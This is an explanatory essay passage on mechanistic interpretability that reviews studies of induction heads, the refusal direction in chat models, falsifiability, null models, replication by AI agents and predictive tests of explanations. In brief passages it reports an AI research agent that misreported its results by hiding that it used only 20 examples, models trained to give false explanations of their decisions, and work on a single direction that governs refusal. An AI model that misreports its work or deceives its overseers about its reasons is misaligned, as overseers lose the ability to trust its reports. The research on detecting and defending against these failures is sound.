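In-context learning also commonly means "few-shot" learning, which Olsson and colleagues mentioned but did not use as their measure. The prompt contains a few solved examples of a task followed by an unsolved one, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and the model has to continue with "Cairo". Copying can't produce this answer, because "Cairo" is not in the prompt.

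*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) offered a different mechanism for such tasks. Researchers average the outputs of certain attention heads over many prompts for one task, then add the averages together. If they insert this "function vector" into a run without useful examples, the model often performs the task anyway. Some but not all of these heads also behaved like induction heads on repeated random text.

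In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To identify function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, inserted a head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They then ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads and tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks. Ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy far more than ablating induction heads, especially in larger models.

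Ablating induction heads also did some damage, but that damage overstated their importance. The top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads hardly overlapped, and in seven models they did not overlap at all. But function-vector heads typically scored higher on the induction test than 90 to 95% of all heads, so ablating many induction heads also removed function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, ablating induction heads in models with over a billion weights did about as much harm as ablating random heads.

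They could also explain why Olsson and colleagues had reached a different conclusion. The two teams had mostly measured different abilities. On the loss-based score, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. Model size also mattered, since the two kinds of head were about equally important for few-shot accuracy in the smallest model.

Yin and Steinhardt also noticed that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads during training, while the reverse never happened. They speculated that learning to copy helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, and suggested testing this by removing induction heads during training.

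In a closely related experiment, Şahin and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights but ignored its errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted. These tokens were 31.7% of the total, and ignoring them meant that training did little to reward copying. After 5,000 training steps, the model could continue a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control model, trained with errors ignored on the same number of randomly chosen tokens, reached 93.5%.

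By the end of training, the model that rarely copied averaged 19.5% on 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, and the ordinary model averaged 20.6%. When the examples never contained the correct answer, the model that rarely copied scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The model that rarely copied also developed function-vector heads without the sudden jump, which is evidence against the stepping-stone idea. These accuracies are low, and the main comparison used one training run of each kind, although two further runs and a larger model showed similar trends. Some weak induction heads also survived.

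Researchers have kept the claim that induction heads copy and refined the claim that they drive in-context learning. Induction heads explain much of the improvement in prediction over a long text, but in larger models they are not the main mechanism of few-shot learning. This correction is itself dependent reuse. Şahin and colleagues could choose which tokens to ignore only because earlier researchers had described the copying mechanism precisely enough to say which tokens it predicts. If that description had been wrong, their model would have kept copying, like the control.

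### Who else depends on them

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, applied the scores for induction heads and function-vector heads, and Yin and Steinhardt's ablation procedure, to three new models. One had started shallow and grown by duplicating its layers, another ran the same block of layers twice, and the third was ordinary. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks and induction heads mattered more for the loss-based score. The first two models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one did. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two early heads. If high-scoring heads did not copy, these results would need a new interpretation.

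In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of how induction heads form, which depends even more plainly on the earlier finding that these heads exist. For a simplified transformer and task, they proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and found in experiments that three of these account for the appearance of an induction head. They also found that the time this takes grows with the square of the length of the text.

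Other work has confirmed the copying claim or made it more exact. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads from two small models reduced their predictions of artificial sequences to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models through training and found that the copying ability appears early but the heads responsible for it keep changing. Studies can therefore rely on the ability more safely than on particular heads halfway through training. The changes also limit what Kapl and colleagues could learn by tracing the final heads backwards, which misses any head that copied for a while and then stopped.

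Sometimes an earlier finding supplies only an idea. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts in which every sum is one too high. Induction heads carry forward a token, and the paper hypothesizes by analogy that some heads carry forward the operation "add one". It tested this with its own interventions, so the result could hold even if the original account of induction heads were wrong. The earlier finding was still useful because it saved some searching.

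Researchers have also started to test how these mechanisms are related. Earlier work had found that function-vector heads largely overlap with "symbolic induction heads", which handle abstract patterns such as ABA, and had conjectured that function vectors serve the same function. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this by inserting a function vector into prompts without examples, which raised accuracy on ABA patterns from 1% to 86%. With the symbolic induction heads switched off, accuracy was still 65%. On ABB patterns, switching them off made no difference. The function vector could therefore replace these heads completely for ABB patterns and partly for ABA patterns, which the overlap alone would not have shown.

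### The refusal direction

Researchers have built on a second finding more quickly. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 openly available chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found one direction in activation space that governs whether the model refuses a request.

Within months, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) built a defence on this result in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. Their training method uses the direction to simulate attacks, and it made three popular models more robust with less computation than existing methods of this type. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* then distinguished the refusal direction from one that reflects whether the model treats a request as harmful. The researchers used this second direction to detect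 unsafe requests about as well as a dedicated safety model, or better. *HARC* (2026) depends on that distinction, because its fine-tuning method couples the two directions to make models safer.

Meanwhile, other researchers were revising the original claim. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reported that several independent directions, and whole cones of directions, govern refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that were dangerous, lacked necessary details or exceeded the model's abilities. Each category had its own direction, and the cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet strengthening any of them increased the model's refusal rate in almost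 the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded the refusal.

This refines the claim, but the defences can still work, because Yu and colleagues needed a direction that influences refusal, even if others do too. Such success is weak evidence for the finding, since a training method can work for reasons its designers did not have in mind.

Some papers use the finding without depending on it. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) presents a general method for finding directions that correspond to concepts, and uses the direction that Arditi and colleagues released for one model as a baseline. The comparison would be just as valid if their explanation of refusal were false. In a citation graph, this citation would look the same as those from the defences.

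### Judging work by the decisions it enables

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues, including Mosbach, want to judge the field by its effects on the outside world. They call work actionable if its insights guide decisions that serve aims beyond interpretability and that people would not otherwise have made. They grade it on how precisely it specifies what to do and how well anyone has tested whether doing it helps. A claim that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low on both. Methods for editing a fact stored in a language model score high, and they grew out of the idea that blocks of neurons act as a memory. Probes used as monitors may also score high.

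Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary alternatives, such as rewording the prompt or training the model a little more. They cite a benchmark on which these alternatives often beat interpretability methods at steering a model's behaviour. They think the field gives researchers too little reason to make such comparisons, because a paper can be accepted for a new method alone. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who complained that the work wasn't actionable enough.

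The researcher David Bau has defended curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and don't ask every study to have an immediate use. This matters for work such as the theory of how induction heads form, which builds directly on earlier findings but may never change a decision outside the field.

The two standards can also conflict in the other direction, when a finding influences outside work that doesn't depend on it being true. Orgad and colleagues credit induction heads with directly influencing the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Mamba's predecessors had no comparable mechanism for in-context learning. That influence would be impressive, but if every claim about induction heads turned out to be false, Şahin and colleagues would have to redo their work, while Mamba would run just as well.

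## Second test: are false claims found and discarded?

A field can reuse its results for years and still be wrong about them. To find its mistakes, it needs falsifiable claims and experiments good enough to refute the false ones.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) thought that interpretability had too few of both. They argued that an appealing picture feels like an explanation whether or not it is accurate. For example, if a neuron responds to images of random static, software that searches for the image that activates it most may produce a plain grey square instead.

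### From a vague claim to a testable one

A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would show it to be false. Leavitt and Morcos began with an example of an unfalsifiable claim: "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function." (A DNN is a deep neural network, and a feature-selective neuron responds mainly to one property, such as curves.) No experiment could count against the claim, because "foundation" is too vague to rule anything out.

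They improved the claim in stages. The first revision predicts that feature-selective neurons exist. This could be false, but finding a few such neurons proves little, since some might exist by chance. The next predicts that ablating them will lower the network's accuracy, which at least concerns cause and effect. The final version sets two ideas against each other:

- If the network relies on individual curve neurons, ablating one should lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neuron is.
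- If it relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a curve direction that runs across many neurons should do more damage than ablating single ones.

This also comes closer to the specific predictions that Meehl wanted.

Even a well-designed ablation can't show whether a network could have learned to manage without a certain neuron, because a network that had the neuron throughout training may depend on it. In separate experiments, Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalised networks during training for class selectivity, the tendency of a neuron to respond to some categories of image more than others. The networks hardly needed class selectivity, and some performed better with less of it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, describes class-selective neurons as a promising early idea that turned out to reveal a side effect of training. So researchers did refute the claim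 that networks need neurons to be class-selective, but the claim is narrow, and neurons can be worth studying even if it is false.

### What counts as repeating an experiment

A result can be checked in three ways, and it can pass one check but fail the next. Rerunning means using the same code, data and model again. Replicating means testing the same claim after changing something that should not matter, such as the prompts or the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). Generalising means checking whether the claim holds for other models.

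Rerunning an experiment doesn't always reproduce its results, even when the network's weights are fixed. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) studies how to detect interventions that produce the correct output through the wrong mechanism. When the researchers ran the same code for one GPT-2 experiment on a different graphics processor, several detection scores changed by up to 0.21, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Small numerical differences had caused the search for an intervention to find a different one. The researchers therefore reported only averages over many configurations.

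Changing the random seed can matter more. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compared ablating the heads of a supposed circuit with ablating randomly chosen heads, first using one random choice and then eight more. In one model the results stayed within about a percentage point of each other, but in another, a large and unexpected effect depended mostly on which heads the seed picked. The paper recommends using at least five seeds whenever a control like this has a large or surprising effect.

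Seeds also set a network's starting weights. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared copies of a small language model, Pythia-14M, that were trained on the same data in the same order but started from different weights. All of them learned to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words in much the same way, but the attention heads most responsible were in different layers. A claim that some heads specialise in this task could therefore have replicated across the copies, even though a claim about what a particular layer does would have failed to.

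Researchers can rarely run such a comparison on the models people use, because few developers release several versions trained from different seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) adds that the available models aren't a representative sample of possible models, since companies and laboratories build them for their own purposes. It recommends open model families such as Pythia and OLMo 2 as a partial remedy.

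A repeatable experiment can still lead to an unstable conclusion, because rerunning it repeats every arbitrary choice. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner et al., 2026) describes an AI agent's study of how a language model completes acronyms. The agent reported a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for its circuit, without mentioning that its code used only the first 20 examples. On the full dataset, the correlation was 0.72. The change happened to favour the circuit, but rerunning the code would not have revealed it, because every run would have given 0.66.

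### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis at the time found spots in the salmon's brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations, because it tested each of the many small volumes in the scan without correcting for the number of tests.

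*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the same treatment to BERT, an older language model, with its weights set at random so that it has learned nothing. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. They reduced the averages at each layer to principal components, the directions along which the averages vary most. Several components correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no relationship).

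Some invented numbers show how easily this happens. Suppose there are 13 layers with 20 components each, and that none of the components has anything to do with sentiment. The expected number of false positives is then

13 × 20 × 0.05 = 260 × 0.05 = 13.

A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 260, or about 0.0002. The chance of even one false positive is then at most 5%. The researchers deliberately left out any such correction to show what an uncorrected analysis would report, and did not expect their correlations to remain significant after one.

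A simple probe trained on the random BERT also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen. This result is harder to dismiss as a fluke, because random weights transform the words of a review but preserve information about them, so a probe can still learn to detect a word like "terrible". Other researchers have used saliency maps, SAEs and searches for circuits to obtain plausible explanations from random networks.

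### Comparing a finding with a null model

The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on null models, systems known to lack the claimed mechanism. The researcher scores the explanation of the trained network, then scores the explanations that the same method produces for B null models. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real score) / (B + 1).

With 20 null models, a trained network that beats all of them has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048. If one null model matches it, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

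The researchers applied this test to probes on a trained BERT, comparing them with probes on 20 random versions of the network. The sentiment probe did far better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than the probes on the random networks. The part-of-speech probe passed only in the middle layers. In a small Pythia model, probes that predicted the locations of places from their names passed in the final layers. The test can therefore confirm a finding as well as reject one.

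The sentiment result is weaker evidence against BERT than it looks, because a layer fails if even one random network happens to score well, and the later layers did show a growing advantage. The probes may have found something BERT had learned, but better-than-chance accuracy was not good evidence of it.

The choice of null model determines what is being tested. Randomising every weight tests whether training made any difference. In the test on place names, the researchers kept the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network) and randomised only the later layers, to find out whether those layers added anything. Researchers can also shuffle the labels, rotate the activations at random or use a partly trained version of the model. Several of these null models need no retraining and at most one run of the network, so researchers have little reason to leave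 them out.

### Why better statistics are not enough

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure. The first and most familiar is estimation error, where a result depends on a small sample, a particular seed or uncorrected tests. The second is misspecification, where even the best explanation of the type being considered fits badly, for instance because the researcher looked for a single direction but the network represents the property in a more complicated way. The third is a mismatch between the measure and the claim, as when someone reads sentiment from a layer with a probe and concludes that the network computes sentiment there. The fourth is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.

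Larger samples and corrected thresholds reduce estimation error, and null models catch many of the mismatches, but none of these methods helps with non-identifiability. For example, suppose a network has an input of 0 or 1 and two internal components, A and B, that both copy it. The output is 1 if either component is 1. A researcher who ablates B by setting it to 0 finds that the network still works, and concludes that A produces the output. Another ablates A and concludes that B does. Both could get tiny p-values by repeating their experiments many times, even though their conclusions conflict.

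Forcing one component to 1 while the input is 0 separates the explanations:

| Experiment | Actual output | "A alone" predicts | "B alone" predicts | "Either is enough" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, no intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last explanation gets every row right. The researcher knew which interventions to try here. In a large network, the components that can replace each other may change with the input, and nobody has a general way to find the interventions that would distinguish the candidate explanations. Even in small networks, researchers have found many incompatible circuits for a single behaviour.

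Simplicity can't always decide between explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend choosing between them by their virtues, such as simplicity, but "A alone" and "B alone" are mirror images, so they have the same virtues. Assuming that the network implements one true algorithm doesn't help either, because a researcher still needs evidence to identify it. If the evidence is insufficient, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that the evidence doesn't rule out.

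The original experiments can never refute either claim in such a pair. Unless someone thinks of a better intervention, both claims will stay in the literature until researchers lose interest in them.

It is unclear how common the problem is. The researchers argue that most of the usual questions in interpretability are non-identifiable, but they prove this only for the two-component network. They infer the general claim from the many failures that others have reported, some of which could have other causes. They leave working out which questions are identifiable to future work. They also exempt exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

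### A scorecard for four kinds of method

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should use interpretability to judge models, alongside tests of the models' answers. It says interpretability claims used for this purpose must be falsifiable and reproducible, and must predict what the network will do under new conditions. By "reproducible", the paper means that a method finds the same mechanism on every run and that the explanation still holds when the data changes.

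One of their examples is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. Suppose a neuron makes it choose the masculine form, and that all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron could represent "doctor", in which case the model is biased, or "male", in which case it may not be. Both readings fit the training data perfectly, so telling them apart requires sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs.

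Their paper ends with a table of verdicts, in which no kind of method meets all three standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models are networks designed to make predictions through labelled concepts. A doctor can correct one of the concepts in a diagnosis and see whether the prediction changes, which is why these models get a "yes" for falsifiability.

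Lee and colleagues give no scoring rules, so another team could not derive the table independently. The "no" for the reproducibility of SAEs has good support. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's latents reappear when researchers retrain it with a different seed, though common and clear-cut latents tend to be stable. The "yes" for probes is much harder to justify. Lee and colleagues hardly discuss probes. Their own definition requires an explanation to survive a change of data, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research in which probes for syntax did not generalise.

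The table also grades methods on falsifiability, although falsifiability is a property of claims. It gives attention weights a "no", which is fair for a heat map presented without a hypothesis. But Olsson and colleagues used attention patterns to identify induction heads and made claims about those heads that other researchers could test and partly correct. The table has no row for circuits, even though Lee and colleagues write that causal and mechanistic work comes closer to the standard set by Leavitt and Morcos. The overall verdict is probably a fair description of common practice, but it is one group's judgement and doesn't identify which published claims are false.

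### Replication by machine

Checking claims one by one is slow. In a study by Bai and colleagues, human experts took an average of 2.2 hours to check a project, and 3.35 hours if people had written it. Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents based on the coding assistant Claude Code, to do this work. The agents run a project's code as well as read its report.

MechEvalAgent assessed 30 interpretability projects. People had written only ten of them, and AI agents had produced the other 20, half of which were attempts to reproduce known results and half answers to open questions. MechEvalAgent used a yes-or-no checklist to assess whether each project's conclusions followed from its results, whether the results were reproducible and whether they generalised. To test reproducibility, one agent repeated the work using the plan and the code but not the report, so that it couldn't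 copy the conclusions. Another agent then compared the two sets of results, allowing a difference of 5%.

Three of the researchers filled in the same checklists, one person per project. They found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that they had missed. The comparison somewhat favours MechEvalAgent, because it examined each project three times and a failure found in any run counted, while each researcher checked a project only once. The full system agreed with the researchers on more than 80% of items, but versions that couldn't run code agreed on only about 45%.

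More than 90% of the projects failed at least one item on reproducibility. That figure may overstate the problem, because one of the items penalises code that repeats a computation without adding information, and humans and machine agreed on that item only 30 to 40% of the time. The human-written projects passed 78.9% of all items on average, slightly more than the projects by AI agents. The difference was much larger for reporting uncertainty, for example with error bars, which 60% of the human-written projects and none of the AI projects did to the required standard.

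The failures among the human-written papers were often mundane. The published code for a method of erasing concepts from a language model lacked the scripts for two of the paper's experiments. A project on how models represent people's beliefs included a notebook that would not open because of missing brackets. Such faults stop others from checking a claim, but they are not evidence that it is false. Passing is also weak evidence that a claim is true. To pass the item on other models, a finding had to hold in only one example, and the agent had up to three tries at finding a suitable model or dataset. Ten projects chosen by the team are also too few to estimate how much of the literature would fail.

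In August 2026, Wang, Fang and colleagues released Mechanist, a system that attempted something closer to independent replication (*Mechanist*, 2026). They chose 16 recent interpretability papers and gave the system only the claim to be tested from each, without the paper or its code, so it had to design the experiment itself. Claude Code and AI Scientist, an older research system, tried to test the same 16 claims.

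Three human experts and two language models then graded each attempt. The human experts gave Mechanist 87.2% for its use of data, 83.3% for experimental design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. These scores were roughly 9 to 13 points higher than Claude Code's and 31 to 38 points higher than those of AI Scientist, which often used up its budget dealing with missing software and misplaced files. Results varied by topic, and Mechanist scored only 67.4% on safety papers.

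These percentages measure how well the systems did the experiments, not how many of the 16 claims turned out to be true. A careful experiment that contradicted a paper could score highly, provided the system gave a plausible reason for the difference. Wang, Fang and colleagues show that machines can now do much of the work of replication, but a more useful figure for the refutation test would be the number of claims that failed in a well-run attempt, together with the reasons.

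## Third test: do explanations predict behaviour they were not built on?

A claim can hold up in every rerun and still only summarise the data it was based on. Fitting known behaviour is weak evidence for an explanation, because researchers can keep adjusting the explanation until it fits. Suppose a network has answered ten yes-or-no questions, and a researcher tries 1,000 wrong explanations that predict its answers no better than a coin toss. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten answers, so there is about a 62% chance that at least one will. An explanation that matches all ten still has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the answers to ten new questions.

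### Grades of held-out behaviour

Held-out behaviour is behaviour that nobody used to choose or adjust the explanation. It comes in roughly four grades of difficulty. For example, researchers might study news articles and conclude that a certain attention head is an induction head, which copies whatever followed the current word the last time that word appeared.

1. **New inputs of the same kind:** they predict what the head will do on other news articles.
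2. **Inputs from a different distribution:** they predict what it will do on computer code or random words.
3. **New interventions:** they predict that the network will stop continuing repeated sequences if they switch the head off.
4. **Other models:** they predict that a separately trained network will contain a head that does the same thing.

The order of difficulty is only approximate, since the effect of switching off one attention head may be easier to predict than behaviour on a very strange text. But new inputs of the same kind are usually the easiest, because a predictor can often do well by interpolating between answers it has already seen, without any insight into the network. For this reason, the benchmark *ALMANACS* (2023) uses test questions that differ from the training questions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a test on unfamiliar inputs to an experiment that scientists run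 only because a theory gave them a reason to.

### Scoring a prediction

An accuracy figure means little without a baseline. Suppose a network answers yes in 160 of 200 held-out cases. Someone who always predicts "yes" is right 80% of the time and makes 40 mistakes. A predictor's skill is the share of the baseline's mistakes that it avoids:

skill = (correct − baseline correct) / (total − baseline correct).

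A perfect predictor has a skill of 1, the baseline has a skill of 0, and anything worse than the baseline is negative. Suppose the baseline gets 160 of 200 cases right, a predictor that uses only the network's past answers gets 168, and one that uses an explanation of the internals gets 170. The two predictors' skills are 8/40 = 0.20 and 10/40 = 0.25. If we take the past-behaviour predictor as the baseline instead, the explanation's skill is 2/32, or about 0.06, so looking inside the network has added very little.

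If the two predictors disagree on ten cases and the explanation is right on six of them, it may have added nothing. A fair coin lands heads at least six times in ten tosses 38% of the time.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, apply a similar rule to explanations that assign an effect to each input. They add up the effects to predict the model's output on unseen data, and compare the squared errors with those from always guessing the average. As a control, they shuffle the explanation and score it again. When they deliberately damaged explanations, the damaged versions scored better than the originals on two established quality measures, complexity and sparseness.

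They also warn that a worthless explanation can yield good predictions. SHAP, a popular method, divides each output among the inputs so that the shares add up to the output minus the model's average output. A researcher might predict a new case by averaging these totals over similar cases. But this only averages the model's own outputs on those cases, so invented shares with the same totals would predict just as well.

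### Can people use explanations to predict?

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether five explanation methods make models more simulatable. They collected 2,166 predictions from students about two models. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

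In the "forward" test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again, so any improvement was over what they could predict from past behaviour alone. In the "counterfactual" test, students saw an input and the model's output, and predicted what the model would do after a change to the input. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases so that students could not succeed by assuming the model was right, as a good model usually is.

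LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a weighted sum, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%. A method that compares each input with a typical example raised accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, from about 63%. No other improvement was clear. The margins of error were mostly around 9 or 10 points, so the study could have missed useful gains. It also made 20 overlapping comparisons, so one of the two successes could easily be due to chance.

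Some explanations failed because they did not cover the new case. For one review, a method gave the presence of the word "bittersweet" as the condition for a positive verdict. The altered review said "teary" instead, so the explanation gave students no basis for predicting the new verdict. Students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students made better predictions with the explanations they rated higher.

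### Explain, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the test and applied it to single neurons. GPT-4 reads texts that strongly activate a neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, and writes a short explanation such as "days of the week". GPT-4 then uses only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some evaluation texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

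OpenAI, the company where they did this work, released explanations for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Correlation was also a substitute for a more demanding measure, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe as

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average).

D(simulated) is the change in the network's output when researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones, and D(average) is the change when they use the neuron's average activation instead. The score is the skill formula again, with the average activation as the baseline. Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation because the ablation score takes a lot of compute.

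OpenAI warned that even high-scoring explanations might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 explanations with scores of at least 0.8. They wrote new sentences containing words that each explanation covered, and searched a large body of text for other words that activated the neuron. The neurons responded in only 64% of the cases their explanations covered, and the explanations covered only 50% of the cases where the neurons responded. For example, a neuron explained as responding to "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in one of the sentences.

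The original score misses such errors because it uses only ten texts per neuron, five that activate it most and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to 2000, but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%, so the mistake will almost never affect the score.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues then tried new interventions. If a neuron represents years, replacing its activation with one from a prompt about a different year should change how the model completes "The year after 2023 is". They found little or no such effect. This is evidence that editing the neurons these explanations pick out is a poor way to control a model. It is weaker evidence against the explanations themselves, because other neurons may carry the same information.

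### Hidden rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) included a past-behaviour baseline in their test. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to follow hidden rules, such as which cars to buy. Each rule depended on one to four of the ten facts in the input. Some copies learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation.

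GPT-5.1 then tried to work out each copy's rule from ten of its decisions, with or without the output of an interpretability tool. A second language model used the proposed rule to predict the copy's decisions on 90 other inputs. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

| Evidence used | No explanation learned | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
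| Ten decisions and the copy's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Ten decisions and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Ten decisions, with a search through possible rules | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact contributed to a decision, was the best of the internal tools. Where the copies had learned no explanation, its skill over the baseline of the ten decisions alone was 4.7/25, or about 0.19. Tools based on SAEs or on tracing circuits never beat that baseline by more than half a point. When a copy explained itself truthfully, asking it worked better than using the internal tools.

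The last row shows the results of a simple program that had no access to the copies' internals but was given the form of the rules. For copies that gave false explanations, it did almost as well as relevance patching, which makes even that method look less impressive. A real auditor would rarely know so much in advance, so the program is a demanding baseline, but it shows how much of the gap better use of past behaviour might close.

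Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any internal tool can add in such a test:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2).

Here I is the information that the tool's output adds about the network's next decision, beyond what the past decisions and any explanation already provide. If I is 0.02 nats, the best possible predictor gains at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or ten percentage points. If I is zero, the tool can't improve the prediction at all, however much detail it gives about the network.

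### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

Internal explanations have done better when the inputs changed. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model's answers would be correct. One task was the sentence completion about John and Mary. According to earlier research, a model that solves it computes whether the answer is the first or second name in the sentence.

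The researchers located this intermediate value in Llama 3 8B. For each new sentence, they copied the value into runs on other sentences that the model completes correctly. If the value means "second", each of those runs should produce its own second name. The more often this happened, the more confident they were that the model would complete the new sentence correctly.

They compared this method, counterfactual simulation, with the model's own confidence and a probe on the last token of the prompt. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. In the price task, the model judges whether an item costs between two given amounts.

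| Task and inputs | Model's confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Names, different language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices, familiar | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Prices, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |

On familiar prices, the probe did best, even though it used no account of how the model does the task. When the currency format changed, the probe did little better than guessing, while the performance of counterfactual simulation fell much less. Across five tasks, counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of ten kinds of unfamiliar input. This is good evidence that the explanations identified something the model relies on. It is also a case of dependent reuse, because the method needs a correct account of the task. Such accounts are scarce. For a broad multiple-choice exam, the researchers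 knew little beyond the format of the questions, and on familiar questions their causal methods did no better than the model's own confidence.

### From an explanation to a guarantee

A compact proof covers every possible input, whereas these experiments test only a sample. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. In the one they examined, the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one smaller, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

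To turn this explanation into a guarantee, they counted an input as a success only if the network would still answer correctly when the unexplained parts contributed as much as possible to a wrong answer. The proportion of successes is a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

Running all 16.8 million inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. A proof that used part of the explanation guaranteed at least 95.3% accuracy with about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer. A proof that used more of the explanation needed about 2²¹ operations but guaranteed only 70.2%. For some kinds of proof, the guarantee was stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely, even when the proofs were equally long.

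An explanation can be right even if the guarantee it supports is weak. Small errors in different parts of a network may mostly cancel, but a proof has to assume they add up unless someone can explain why they don't. In one calculation, this worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error.

The study also includes a successful prediction about other models. The mechanism that the researchers found in one network held in all 151. This is a mild version of the test because the networks differed only in their random seeds, but many claims about individual attention heads would fail it.

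### A failure foreseen from the inside

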